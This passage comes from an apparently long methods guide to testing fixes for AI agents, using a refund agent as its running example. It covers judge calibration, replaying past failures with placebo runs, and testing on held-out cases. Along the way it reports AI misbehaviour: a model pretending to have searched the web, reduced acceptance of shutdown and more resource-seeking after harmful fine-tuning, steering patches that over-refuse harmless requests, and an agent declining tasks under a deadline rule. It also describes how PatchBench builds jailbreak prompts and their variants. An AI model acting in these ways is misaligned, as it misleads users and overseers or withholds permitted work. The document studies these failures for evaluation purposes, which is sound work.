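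False positives cause most of the error because acceptable replies far outnumber failures. After the patch, nearly three-quarters of the flags are false alarms. In a test this small, an engineer can read all 37 or so flagged replies and discard the false alarms. That leaves 14.4 failures before the patch and 3.6 after, which is again a 75% reduction, provided the judge misses the same share of failures in both versions.

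### Correcting the rate

When there are too many flags to read, a formula can remove the average distortion. The observed rate is

observed = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate),

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges. For the refund agent, the corrected rates are (11.8 − 5)/0.85 = 8% and (6.7 − 5)/0.85 = 2%.

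The two error rates have to come from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that people have labeled and the judge has also scored. If the 5% false-positive rate comes from 5 false alarms in 100 acceptable replies, its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 11%. Across that range, the patched agent's corrected failure rate could be from zero to about 5%. The formula can give a negative rate when the observed rate is below the false-positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero when it uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers make similar points.

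The difference between two versions is more stable, but only if the judge has the same error rates on both. The false-positive rate then cancels out of the numerator, and the corrected effect is 5.1/0.85, or 6 points. Across that range of false-positive rates, from 2% to 11%, the corrected effect would vary only from 5.8 to 6.5 points.

### When the fix changes the judge's mistakes

Suppose the patch makes the agent explain the refund policy at length, and the judge misclassifies some of these explanations as promises, so its false-positive rate on the new version is 10%. The judge would then flag 11.6% of the patched agent's replies, compared with 11.8% before, and the patch would seem to have had almost no effect even though it removed three-quarters of the failures.

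The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose a useless patch only makes the agent terser, and the judge's false-positive rate falls from 5% to 1%. The true failure rate is still 8%, but the observed rate falls from 11.8% to 8.1%. If the engineer corrects the new rate using the judge's error rates on the old version, the result is 3.7%, as if the patch had more than halved the failures. The correction enlarges the spurious change because it divides it by 0.85, and with a poor judge the divisor might be 0.2 or 0.3.

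Style can have this kind of effect. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers in different styles, then ran several safety judges on them. Rewriting answers as stories raised one judge's miss rate by 24 percentage points, while human verdicts barely changed. Length is easier to test. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) gave one judge a terse refusal and a padded, content-free refusal for each of a set of harmful requests, and found no sign that padding explained the safety gains it reported. The maker of the refund agent could run the same test with short and long refusals.

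Li measured how much three judges' errors varied between versions of coding agents, using 20 pairs of versions. The judges accepted many patches that failed the tests, and they accepted stronger agents' failed patches more often than weaker agents' failed patches for the same problems. On average, this favored the newer version by 2.8 points. Correcting the new version's score with the judges' error rates on the old version raised the average error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

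In the retail part of τ-bench, Li found a case where a judge reversed the benchmark's ranking of two models. GPT-4o's success rate was 9 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by the benchmark's scoring, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, scored GPT-4o 17.8 points higher. The written policy prohibited agents from calling a tool and answering the customer in the same turn, which Claude did in every conversation. The benchmark's scoring did not check that rule, but the judge had instructions to assess whether the agent followed the policy. The judge cited the rule in about a third of the cases where it rejected a Claude conversation that the benchmark had counted as a success. A prompt patch could easily change a habit like this without affecting the target behavior.

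High overall accuracy doesn't rule out such problems. Crayton asked models about invented films, cities and scientists, then compared their replies to a neutral follow-up prompt with their replies to follow-ups that pressed for an answer. The automatic scorer agreed with a reference rater on 92% of a balanced sample. Yet on 300 matched cases, one kind of pressure raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer's labels, but by 2.3 points according to the reference rater's, with an interval that included zero. The reference rater was also a language model, so the study doesn't show which estimate is right. Running more cases makes a biased estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias, as Schultzberg (2026) points out in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*

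The remedy is to have people label outputs from both versions. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) advises reporting the judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate for each model, and the difference between the models' values. On biology questions, the result for one judge was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Using one calibration for both models could make the better one appear worse with high confidence. Separate calibrations avoid that bias but need many labels. With 48 labeled responses per prompt, Crayton's corrected estimate of one effect was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

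A newer method, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to reduce their noise:

estimate = human-labeled rate + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate on the labeled ones).

The weight λ is small when the judge's verdicts correlate weakly with the human ones, so a bad judge does little harm. The benefit of using a judge may also be small. In Li's simulated audits of 80 coding tasks, which used test results in place of human labels, PPI++ narrowed the interval for the difference between two versions by only 5%.

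### Keeping the judge fixed

The judge model, its prompt and the rubric (the written scoring criteria) must be the same for both versions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang (2026) wrote 12 judge prompts with the same definition of harm and had one judge model use each prompt to score the same stored answers. For DeepSeek V3's answers, the measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. An engineer who improved the judge's prompt between the "before" and "after" tests could see a change of that size without any fix. For GPT-4.1's answers, the range was only 2.1 percentage points, so the effect is hard to predict.

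The safest routine is to save every reply and score both versions' replies in the same session, since a provider may update a judge model without renaming it. If the rubric is flawed, the engineer can change it, but must then rescore both sets of replies. Li's results show that even a fixed judge is not enough, because its errors can change when the replies do.

### Certifying that a rate is below a limit

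Sometimes a company needs to show that failures are now below some limit, such as 5%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give a test for this that uses a large set of judge-scored outputs and a small set with human labels. It first converts the limit into the rate that the judge would report. For the refund judge, a true rate of 5% would appear as 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.05, or 9.25%. The test then subtracts a safety margin, so that an agent exactly at the limit would pass only about 5% of the time:

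margin = 1.645 × √[*a*′(1 − *a*′)/*n* + *a*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *a*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀].

Here *a* is the limit, *a*′ the converted limit, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate. The judge scores *n* outputs, and people label *n*₁ failures and *n*₀ acceptable outputs. With 10,000 judged conversations and 500 labeled ones, including 10 failures, the margin is 1.8 points. The patched agent passes because its observed rate of 6.7% is below the resulting threshold of about 7.5%.

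Nearly three-quarters of the variance behind that margin comes from uncertainty about the false-positive rate, so judging more conversations would hardly help. The company would do better without the judge. By these formulas, an agent with a true rate of 2% would pass about 76% of the time with the judge, but about 97% of the time in a test using only the 500 human labels. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when a judge improves on human labels alone, which here requires a false-positive rate below about 0.5%. In their experiments on toxic comments and unsafe answers, good judges added power, but those failures were probably much more common than the refund agent's. They also warn that their approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures.

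### Testing the whole measurement

In an October 2026 study of "disposition drift", meaning changes in a model's tendencies, Kaplan checked the measurement first for consistency and then against known results. Kaplan trained two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that were subtly harmful, and then tested whether the models sought more resources than a task needed, accepted being stopped, and refused harmful requests.

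In a paired design, each fine-tuned model answered the same questions as a reference model, a copy fine-tuned only on correct answers. This reference was needed because fine-tuning can change behavior whatever its content. For example, with its reasoning switched off, Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points after training on correct advice alone.

For the null test, every model answered every question twice. The true difference between two samples from the same model is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Across 40 model setups, the two samples differed by an average of 0.6 points on the self-interest questions. The 95% interval excluded zero in two cases, the number expected by chance.

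The positive controls were the known doses of harmful training. If the measurement works, a larger dose should produce a larger change. The table gives the change in how often each model declined extra resources or access, in percentage points relative to the reference:

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
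| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

When Qwen wrote out its reasoning before answering, training that was three-quarters harmful had no detectable effect, and Kaplan could rule out a change of more than 3 points. With reasoning off, the same model's score shifted by 30 points. Both results can be correct, but a team that tested only with reasoning on would have wrongly concluded that the model hadn't changed.

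When the classifier scored the same 600 replies again, 98.5% of its labels stayed the same. In the comparisons where Kaplan separated the sources of noise, the classifier contributed at most 16% of it, so adding questions would improve precision more than improving the classifier would. Consistent labels can still be wrong, and on a separate set of medical answers the classifier recognized only 77% of the harmful ones, with no false alarms. It labeled 54% of the fully harmful Qwen model's answers as harmful when reasoning was off, so the correction formula would put the true figure near 70%.

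The null test compares two samples from the same model, so it can't establish that a judge's biases cancel between two versions, as Kaplan assumes they do. A judge that misreads only the new version's style would still pass the test.

Evaluators should also choose the bound for a claim of "no change" before the test. Kaplan did not do this before the October measurements, but had done it in an earlier study. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) set the bound in advance at 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and accepted two versions as equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for their difference lay within it. A compressed 4-bit copy of a Qwen model passed, with a difference of 0.01. A second null test used a faster way of generating text that in theory leaves the output probabilities unchanged. During development, it exposed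 two bugs that would otherwise have looked like losses of quality. Two faster versions that skip many of the model's layers were positive controls, because earlier runs had measured how much quality they lost. The judge ranked them correctly, but their losses were nearly twice what those runs had suggested.

Kaplan notes that most of this method would also work for a changed system prompt. The maker of the refund agent could run the old version twice, and also run a version whose instructions encourage generous refunds. If the judge finds a large difference between the two runs of the old version, or none between the old version and the generous one, its verdict on the patch is very weak evidence.

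## How is a past failure replayed with and without the fix?

Once the maker of the refund agent has a reliable scorer, it can return to the conversation that led to the complaint. There, the customer described a canceled trip, the agent looked up the booking, and its fifth reply promised a refund that company policy forbids. In a counterfactual replay, the maker restores everything to its state just before that reply, lets the agent continue several times with the patch and several times without it, and compares how often the agent promises the refund in each case.

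### What to record

A chat log is rarely enough to replay a failure, because it leaves out most of what the model received. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) built SymTrace, a program that records AI agents' runs and can replay them later. For every call to a model, SymTrace stores all the messages in order, the model's settings, the descriptions of the available tools, the required response format and the response. For every tool call, it stores the tool's name, the arguments and the result. It also stores the task, the starting state and the order of events, since agents working in parallel may act in a different order the next time.

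A model's name doesn't always identify its version. Luan and colleagues requested "deepseek-v4-flash" from a hosted service and could not confirm which revision they had used. If the provider has replaced the model since the failure, the replay tests the fix on a model that never made the original mistake. The date and time belong in the record too, because many agents read them from the computer and act on them.

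### Restoring the moment before the failure

When an agent works only on files under version control, an engineer can check out the files as they stood before the failure. Databases and websites are harder to restore.

One way to replay a failure is to repeat the agent's actions. *ReplayRCA*, an October 2026 benchmark that measures how well language models repair other agents' failed runs, is set in the simulated back office of an online shop. An action there has the same effect every time, so the benchmark can rebuild any moment in a run by repeating the recorded actions from the start. Before changing anything, it checks that every result matches the recording byte for byte.

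SymTrace is meant for tools whose results can change, so it replays recorded results up to a chosen restart point. It restarts the agent's software and intercepts each request to a model or tool. If the request matches the recorded one, SymTrace returns the recorded result without contacting the model or tool. If the request differs, the replay stops. At the restart point, SymTrace applies the fix and reconnects the agent to the live model and tools.

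A prompt patch makes it harder to match replayed requests to their recordings, because the system message is part of every request to the model. If the patch were in place from the start, even the first request would differ from its recording. The maker of the refund agent could avoid this by restoring the conversation under the old system message and adding the patch only at the restart point.

### The placebo run

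Because failures often disappear on a rerun anyway, *ReplayRCA* pairs every repair with a placebo run that restarts the agent at the same step. The repairs in this benchmark are very small: a model picks one step of the failed run and replaces the agent's action there with a different one. The score is

repair = (1/*k*) Σ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*′) − (1/*k*) Σ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*ₜ),

where *t* is the restart step, *a*′ is the replacement action, *a*ₜ is the agent's original action, and *Y*ⱼ is 1 if continuation *j* completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. The first term is the success rate with the repair, and the second is the success rate of the placebo. Both arms go through the same restoring and restarting, so any effect of that machinery should cancel. *ReplayRCA* runs five continuations in each arm. To test a prompt patch the same way, an engineer would use the new system message in the first arm and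 the old one in the second.

When *ReplayRCA* restarted its failed runs at random steps and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without this placebo, successes that came from restarting alone would have been credited to the repair.

The placebo has to start at the same step as the repair, because the chance of recovery varies along a run. In one of the benchmark's runs, an agent worked out a customer's compensation for late deliveries, but its email to the customer failed the final check. Of the 13 models that tried to repair this run, nine rewrote the email. For seven of those nine, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one in five for the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier, and none of its five continuations succeeded. The placebo at that step succeeded three times out of five, so the change may have made things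 worse rather than had no effect, although a gap that size between two sets of five runs can easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.17).

*ReplayRCA* used only failures that happen nearly every time. An agent had to fail a task in at least two of three fresh attempts, which left 78 failures. The benchmark then restarted each one five times just before the agent's first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, and kept the 62 that recovered at most once. On these, the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63). The other 12 models raised it by 32.3 to 48.4 points, but no two of the 13 differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

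In a second test, a model monitored each run in progress and could replace one action before the outcome was known. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate of the failing runs by 30.6 points, compared with 45.2 points when it was given the whole failed run first. The other three models tested both ways showed no significant difference. The second test is closer to using a prompt patch, which also has to work before anyone knows that a run is going wrong.

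### Where to restart

The quickest way to replay the refund complaint is to regenerate only the fifth reply. The maker could also regenerate that reply and continue the conversation, with a language model playing the customer, or rerun the whole conversation from the first message.

Restarting late in a run takes fewer runs, because each one starts in the situation where the agent tends to fail. Suppose only one full rerun in five reaches a decision about a refund. At that point, the agent makes a forbidden promise 40% of the time without the patch and 10% with it. Over full reruns, the rates are 8% and 2%, and detecting the difference takes about 200 runs per version. If every run starts just before the decision, about 30 per version are enough.

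A late restart can also hide the effect of a fix. A patch that makes the agent check the fare rules in its second reply can't help if the replay begins at the fifth, after the agent has already failed to check them. And if the maker regenerates only one reply, it won't see whether the agent makes the same promise one message later. Rerunning the whole conversation avoids both problems but needs many more runs.

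It may not be obvious which step in a long run caused a failure. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) planted one faulty step in each of a set of runs and gave the records to a language model, which named that step or one next to it only 57.3% of the time. Their system, *VERSE*, which automatically edits an agent's instructions and tools, therefore tests a suspected step by removing or replacing it, replaying the rest of the run and checking whether the failure still occurs. *VERSE* also reruns subsets of the steps to find a short sequence that still produces the same error. In the median case, this shortened a failed run from 129 steps to 8.

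Luan and colleagues measured how much restoring a run's history helps to reproduce its failure. They gave 200 web tasks to three multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up the work, and 536 of the 600 runs failed. Human annotators marked the earliest step where each failed run went wrong. The researchers then tried to reproduce each failure three times by rerunning the whole task and three times by restoring the run and restarting at the marked step. All runs used a temperature of zero.

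A full rerun reproduced the same failure 67.97% of the time, compared with 80.78% for a controlled replay. All three attempts reproduced it for 41.42% of the failures with full reruns and 52.43% with replay. The gain would probably have been larger if the marked steps had come later. In the 71% of cases where SymTrace had only two or three events to restore, replay beat the full rerun by 9.8 points, compared with 25.7 points in cases with nine or more. Replays could still diverge after an identical history. On one task, three replays from the same point gave three different answers, none of which the agent had evidence for.

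The researchers used a language model to judge whether two failures were the same. They checked 72 of its judgments and found five clear errors. In all five, the model had missed a reproduction, so the true reproduction rates are probably a little higher than measured.

### Retries that look like repairs

Luan and colleagues fully reran each of 536 failures up to three times without changing anything. About a third of the reruns did not reproduce the original failure, but most of those failed in some other way. Only 6.90% of the failures ended in a success. An engineer who checked only whether the original error had disappeared would have counted many more successes.

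Two common remedies did no better than plain reruns. Asking the agents to reflect on their failed answer repaired 4.29% of the failures, and having a second agent criticize the answer repaired 3.73%. Of 54 runs that originally succeeded, 39 failed at least once when each was rerun three times.

Some of the successes had little to do with the original problem. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, and the pages the agents retrieved didn't contain the data. One rerun answered 30% anyway, with a note that it relied on general historical patterns, and the benchmark's scorer accepted the answer.

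A targeted intervention worked better. An automated judge looked for a suspicious step, such as an action the agent kept repeating without progress. SymTrace restored the run up to that step, and the agent continued from there with an instruction that addressed the symptom. A single attempt repaired 20.15% of the failures, whereas restarting at a random step without information about the symptom repaired 3.73%.

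The difference is large, but the targeted method changed both the restart point and the instruction, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Separating them would have required a third arm that restarted at the suspicious step with no instruction. According to *ReplayRCA*, none of the earlier replay methods it reviews reported a placebo at the same step.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, did include such an arm. The experiment used 55 wrong runs that automatic checks had caught, for example because the agent's total didn't match the figures its tools had returned. Dubey rolled each run back to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, then let it continue with one of several hints, three times per hint:

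| After the rollback, the agent received | Wrong runs repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing new (a plain retry) | 16% |
| The name of the check that failed | 45% |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The full finding, with figures | 36% |
| An instruction to use its calculator | 28% |

The plain retry shows that about a third of the 45% would have happened without any hint. The remaining 29 points are good evidence that naming the failed check helped (*p* = 0.0005). This was the only hint whose advantage over a plain retry survived a Bonferroni correction. Giving the agent more information didn't help more, even though 26 of the 55 detailed hints contained the correct total. But the order of the hints is uncertain, because the gap between 45% and 36% is only about five runs and Dubey compared each hint only with the plain retry.

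*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) does not include a plain retry for comparison. It tries up to three replacements for each step of a failed run and counts the run as repaired if any replacement leads to success. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%. If a retry succeeded 16% of the time whatever its content, as in Dubey's experiment, at least one of three would succeed 41% of the time. The tasks were different, so this doesn't estimate how many of the 555 repairs were luck, and that number is unknown without a placebo. The same doubt applies to using a changed outcome to decide which step caused a failure, as *REFLECT* does. *VERSE* is stricter and counts a task as fixed only if it passes twice, but an unchanged agent that fails half the time would still pass twice in a quarter of cases.

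*CausalFlow* executed the corrected code for programming tasks, but it could not rerun the later steps of web research tasks, so a language model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded. The researchers checked 30 of these repairs by hand on each of two browsing benchmarks and judged 90.9% and 86.2% of them correct. But the prompt that produced the repairs contained the right answer, along with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered the score by 21 percentage points on one benchmark and 6 on the other. A prediction like this can suggest where a run went wrong, but it is poor evidence that a fix changes an agent's behavior, because the agent never runs again with the fix.

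### Five old failures for $3.55

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi carried out the kind of replay that a single developer could copy. From the failures of the coding agents in his own project, he chose five that had a clear triggering task and a self-contained fix. For each one he made two copies of the project's files, one exactly as it stood before the fix and one with only the fix added. Neither copy could send changes anywhere else. Both had the same neutral entry in their change history, so the agent couldn't tell from it which copy it was in. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then tried each task three times in each copy:

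| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left outdated counts in the documentation | Code check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoted a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Used an em-dash in a cover letter | Code check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Deleted unsaved notes with a reset command | Code check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
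| Greatly overestimated how long a task would take | Written rule | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

Only the outdated counts recurred. With the check, the agent made the same mistake at first, but the check rejected its work and listed the lines to correct, and the agent corrected them. The one-sided *p*-value is 0.10. Three runs per version are too few to get a two-sided *p*-value below 0.05. Even a perfect result, 3 of 3 against 0 of 3, gives 0.10, while 4 of 4 against 0 of 4 falls below 0.05.

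The zeros in the table are weak evidence that the failures are gone, because three clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. They also don't show that the fixes are unnecessary. Both copies included a written ban on em-dashes, so that replay tested only the additional code check. In the reset scenario, the agent never tried the dangerous command, so the check had nothing to block.

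Hassanzadeh Aliabadi adds that he had to reconstruct the prompts and that the original failures involved different models. When a failure didn't return, the newer model may have avoided it, or the reconstructed prompt may have left out whatever triggered it.

The fifth replay went wrong because he had restored the files but not the clock. The agent read the date from the computer, 19 October 2026, and the deadlines in the old files looked imminent. A project rule required it to question non-essential work when a deadline was close, so it declined the task in all six runs. The same rule also caused the missing run in the first row. He recommends running future replays under a false system date. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, carried out the task and overestimated the time in two of three runs with the rule and two of three without it.

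Together, the 30 sessions took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. At that price, replaying one of these failures 50 times with the fix and 50 times without it would cost about $12.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A company with many users can replay ordinary conversations in bulk, as OpenAI now does before releasing a model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers take ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, remove identifying information, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. A language model then scores the replies for 20 kinds of bad behavior, such as deceiving the user about tools. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. After each release,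 the researchers could compare the rates of bad behavior predicted from the replays with the real rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the replay's predictions of how often a behavior would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5. When the real rate of a behavior changed by at least that factor from one model to the next, the replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. It was less useful for smaller changes. For GPT-5.4, the predictions were no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The method also can't measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

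One prediction was far too low. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The replay predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2.

To find out where such errors came from, Williams and colleagues did a large-scale placebo run, in which GPT-5.4 regenerated replies in its own conversations. The model and the conversations are the same as in real use, so apart from chance, any difference from the real rate must come from the replay. Most of the largest errors did come from the replay. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replay used different software from the live product to generate replies, and they have since corrected this.

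A team that tests a fix can easily make the same mistake by comparing the old version's failure rate in real use with the new version's rate in replay. If replay lowered the failure rate by the same factor by which the calculator prediction was off, a useless fix would seem to remove 95% of the failures. Replaying both versions with the same software avoids this. The team can then compare the old version's replayed rate with its rate in real use to see how realistic the replay is.

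Another worry is that the new version has to continue a history that the old version wrote. For example, the history given to an agent with the refund patch might include a third reply that hints at a refund, which the patched agent would not have written. The same study offers some evidence on this. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's replies in conversations from GPT-5.2's time with its replies in conversations from its own. Without the errors from the replay software, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This result comes from single chat replies by closely related models. The effect could well be larger in a long agent run, where the old version's choices add up.

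Researchers outside the large companies don't have such logs, so OpenAI also regenerated the last reply in about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations. Estimates of how common a failure is were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations, so public data can give a rough estimate.

### When the agent leaves the recorded path

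A successful fix often makes the agent do something it didn't do in the original run, so the recording doesn't contain the results the agent needs to continue. For example, the patched refund agent might look up fare rules that the old one never opened. From that point, the replay has to use live tools, copies of them, or simulated ones.

Live tools may give different answers than they did in the original run. In one of SymTrace's replays, Wikipedia rejected a request it had answered the first time, because the agent had sent too many requests. Replaying with live tools can also do harm, for example if the agent sends the customer another email or pays out a refund. A separate copy of the system avoids both problems, but few companies can copy everything an agent interacts with.

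For coding agents, OpenAI uses a language model to simulate the tool results. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI employees. A second model saw a real continuation and a simulated one side by side and had to pick the real one. At first it wrongly picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They note that the original session is less useful when the new model takes a very different path, so the simulation may be least accurate in the runs that a fix changes the most.

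Returning an action's recorded result also doesn't recreate the action's effects. If the old refund agent opened a complaint file, the replay returns the message that the file exists, but the file isn't in the database. The patched agent may then look for it, find nothing and fail for a reason unrelated to the patch. Luan and colleagues warn that a replay is reliable only if later steps don't depend on such changes to the outside system, or if the engineer restores that system too. They did not exclude such cases from their own 536 failures.

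If the failure doesn't return even in the placebo runs, the replay gives no evidence about the fix. The replay may lack the original trigger, the model may have changed, or the failure may have been rare from the start. More placebo runs can show whether the failure is rare or gone.

This problem seems likely to grow as agents improve. *ReplayRCA* also tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, which completed 92% of a set of harder tasks on the first attempt. Of the failures in 210 first attempts, only three recurred when the agent tried the task again. When the benchmark replayed those three with nothing changed, the agent succeeded in 60% to 80% of the continuations, so none of them qualified. To test a fix for such an agent, its maker would have to replay many different failures with and without the fix and pool the results, because the agent would usually succeed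 on a replay of any single failure even without the fix.

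## Does the fix hold on cases it was not written for?

A patched agent can pass fifty replays of the refund complaint and still promise forbidden refunds to other customers, because the patch may work only when some detail of that one conversation is present, such as the canceled trip.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded a series of such narrow fixes in his own project, where the documentation kept going out of date. On 24 September 2026 he added a check for files that have to change together. Wrong counts of skills and scripts then appeared, and he added checks for those on 3 October. He fixed references to retired scripts on 9 October, and on 14 October two audits found 38 more outdated statements. Each check stopped the pattern it described, but the same fault appeared in another form within one to nine days.

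### Cases at increasing distance

Held-out cases can be very similar to the original failure or quite unlike it. For the refund agent, they might look like this, with the most similar first:

| Kind of case | Example | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Can I get my money back?", with typing errors | The patch depends on particular words |
| Other language or format | The same request in French, or inside a pasted email | The patch depends on the form of the message |
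| Same fault in a new task | The customer wants a baggage fee waived, which policy forbids | The patch covers refunds but not unauthorized promises |
| Long conversation | The refund request comes after forty messages about other things | The instruction loses its influence as the text grows |
| Harmless look-alike | The customer is owed a refund, or only asks how refunds work | The patch blocks too much |

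The written definition of the target behavior determines whether the baggage case belongs in the test. If the definition covers only refunds, a waived baggage fee is a different fault. But a company that wants its agent to stop making unauthorized promises needs to know about both faults.

Each kind of case needs its own failure rate. If 80 of 100 cases are rewordings, a patch that works only on rewordings will seem 80% effective. The old version has to run on every kind too, because it may rarely fail on some of them.

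### PatchBench

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind around jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful help it should refuse. They took 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets, kept 15,314 and ran them on eight open models. They filtered the answers with a classifier, ranked them with a language model and read the top candidates themselves, which left 400 clear failures, 50 for each model.

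Mistral Large then wrote 29 neighbors for each failure, for 30 prompts including the original. Nineteen of the neighbors are harmful variants: ten paraphrases, two translations (French and Spanish), three changes of punctuation, three versions with spelling or grammar mistakes, and one with upper and lower case swapped. Of the ten harmless neighbors, five keep the structure of the request and five reuse its alarming words. If the original is "How do I silence a pistol with household materials?", a neighbor with the same structure might be "How do I quieten a fan with household materials?", and one that reuses its alarming words might be "When were pistol silencers invented?"

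The patches in this study use activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally while it runs and leaves its prompt and weights alone. The simplest method, AST, pushes the model toward refusal on every input. CAST does so only when the input resembles known harmful prompts, while AlphaSteer and AdaSteer adjust the push to each input. Averaged over four small models, the results were:

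| Patch | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbors not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 98.4% |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% |
| AST | 90.2% | 51.5% |

Models patched with AST refuse about half of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and Gemma 4B refuses 72% of them, although AST looks like the best patch on harmful prompts alone. A general test can miss this kind of damage. On Llama 8B, CAST lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points but raised the refusal rate on these harmless requests by 26 points.

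The two harmless families also help explain what a patch responds to. On Llama 8B, AlphaSteer rarely refused harmless prompts because of their words but often refused those structured like harmful requests. CAST did more damage through structure on Llama and more through words on Gemma. AST did heavy damage through both on several models.

Even without a patch, the models refused 30.4% of the harmful set, though they had answered all the original prompts. This was mostly because rewording a prompt was enough to make the failure disappear. An engineer who tested only the patched version on reworded prompts would credit the patch with those refusals.

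The score for harmful prompts averages over the original and its 19 variants, so paraphrases make up half the score and translations a tenth. A patch that failed on every translation could still score 90%. All the variants are also close to the original, with no new tasks or long conversations. Canesse and colleagues tuned the patches on other prompts from the same families, which probably made the test easier than for a patch whose author had never seen such variants.

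Canesse and colleagues had GPT-4o write a second set of neighbors to check whether the results depended on the model that wrote them. The averages moved by at most 6.4 points, and the four methods kept their order on both measures. Individual results were less stable; for CAST on Gemma, the share of harmless neighbors not refused fell from 76.8% to 66.4%. The order did change on a much larger model, Llama-4-Scout, where AST refused only 5.5% of the harmless neighbors and AlphaSteer refused 25.2%. The ranking of patches seems to depend more on the model being patched than on the model that writes the tests.

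### Dividing the known failures

A company that has already collected many complaints can reserve some for testing a fix, but only if it divides them before anyone writes the fix. Suppose the maker of the refund agent has 90 complaints about forbidden promises. It first groups complaints that describe the same situation, so that the engineer doesn't see a version of a test case while writing the fix. If that leaves 60 distinct situations, it can randomly assign 30 to a working set and keep the other 30 hidden as a test set. The engineer can read the working set, write patches for it and compare them on it as often as necessary. After choosing a patch, the engineer runs it once on the test set, alongside the old version.

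The maker needs to rerun the old version on the locked stories because recorded failures often pass on a rerun. If the old version still fails on 40% of them, about 30 runs per version are enough to detect a drop in the failure rate to 10%. Detecting a drop to 25% would take about 150 runs per version, so the maker would have to add new stories.

If the patch does badly and the engineer reads the held-out failures to improve it, those stories can no longer serve as held-out cases, and the next patch needs new ones. An engineer with only one complaint can't split it into working and held-out sets, and so has to write all the held-out cases, preferably with help from someone who hasn't seen the patch.

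### Why the winning patch disappoints

If an engineer tests ten useless patches, the one with the best score will seem to work by luck. Real candidates differ in quality, but luck still inflates the winner's measured improvement. Suppose the unpatched agent fails on 40% of some difficult conversations. The engineer writes 16 patches whose true failure rates average 30%, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and runs each patch once on 50 conversations. Each measured rate then has a standard error of about 6.5 points, which is larger than the 4-point standard deviation of the true rates.

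Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this situation. If *s* is the standard deviation of the true rates and *e* that of the random error that the candidates don't share, the winner's result is on average too good by

overstatement = κ × *e*² / √(*s*² + *e*²),

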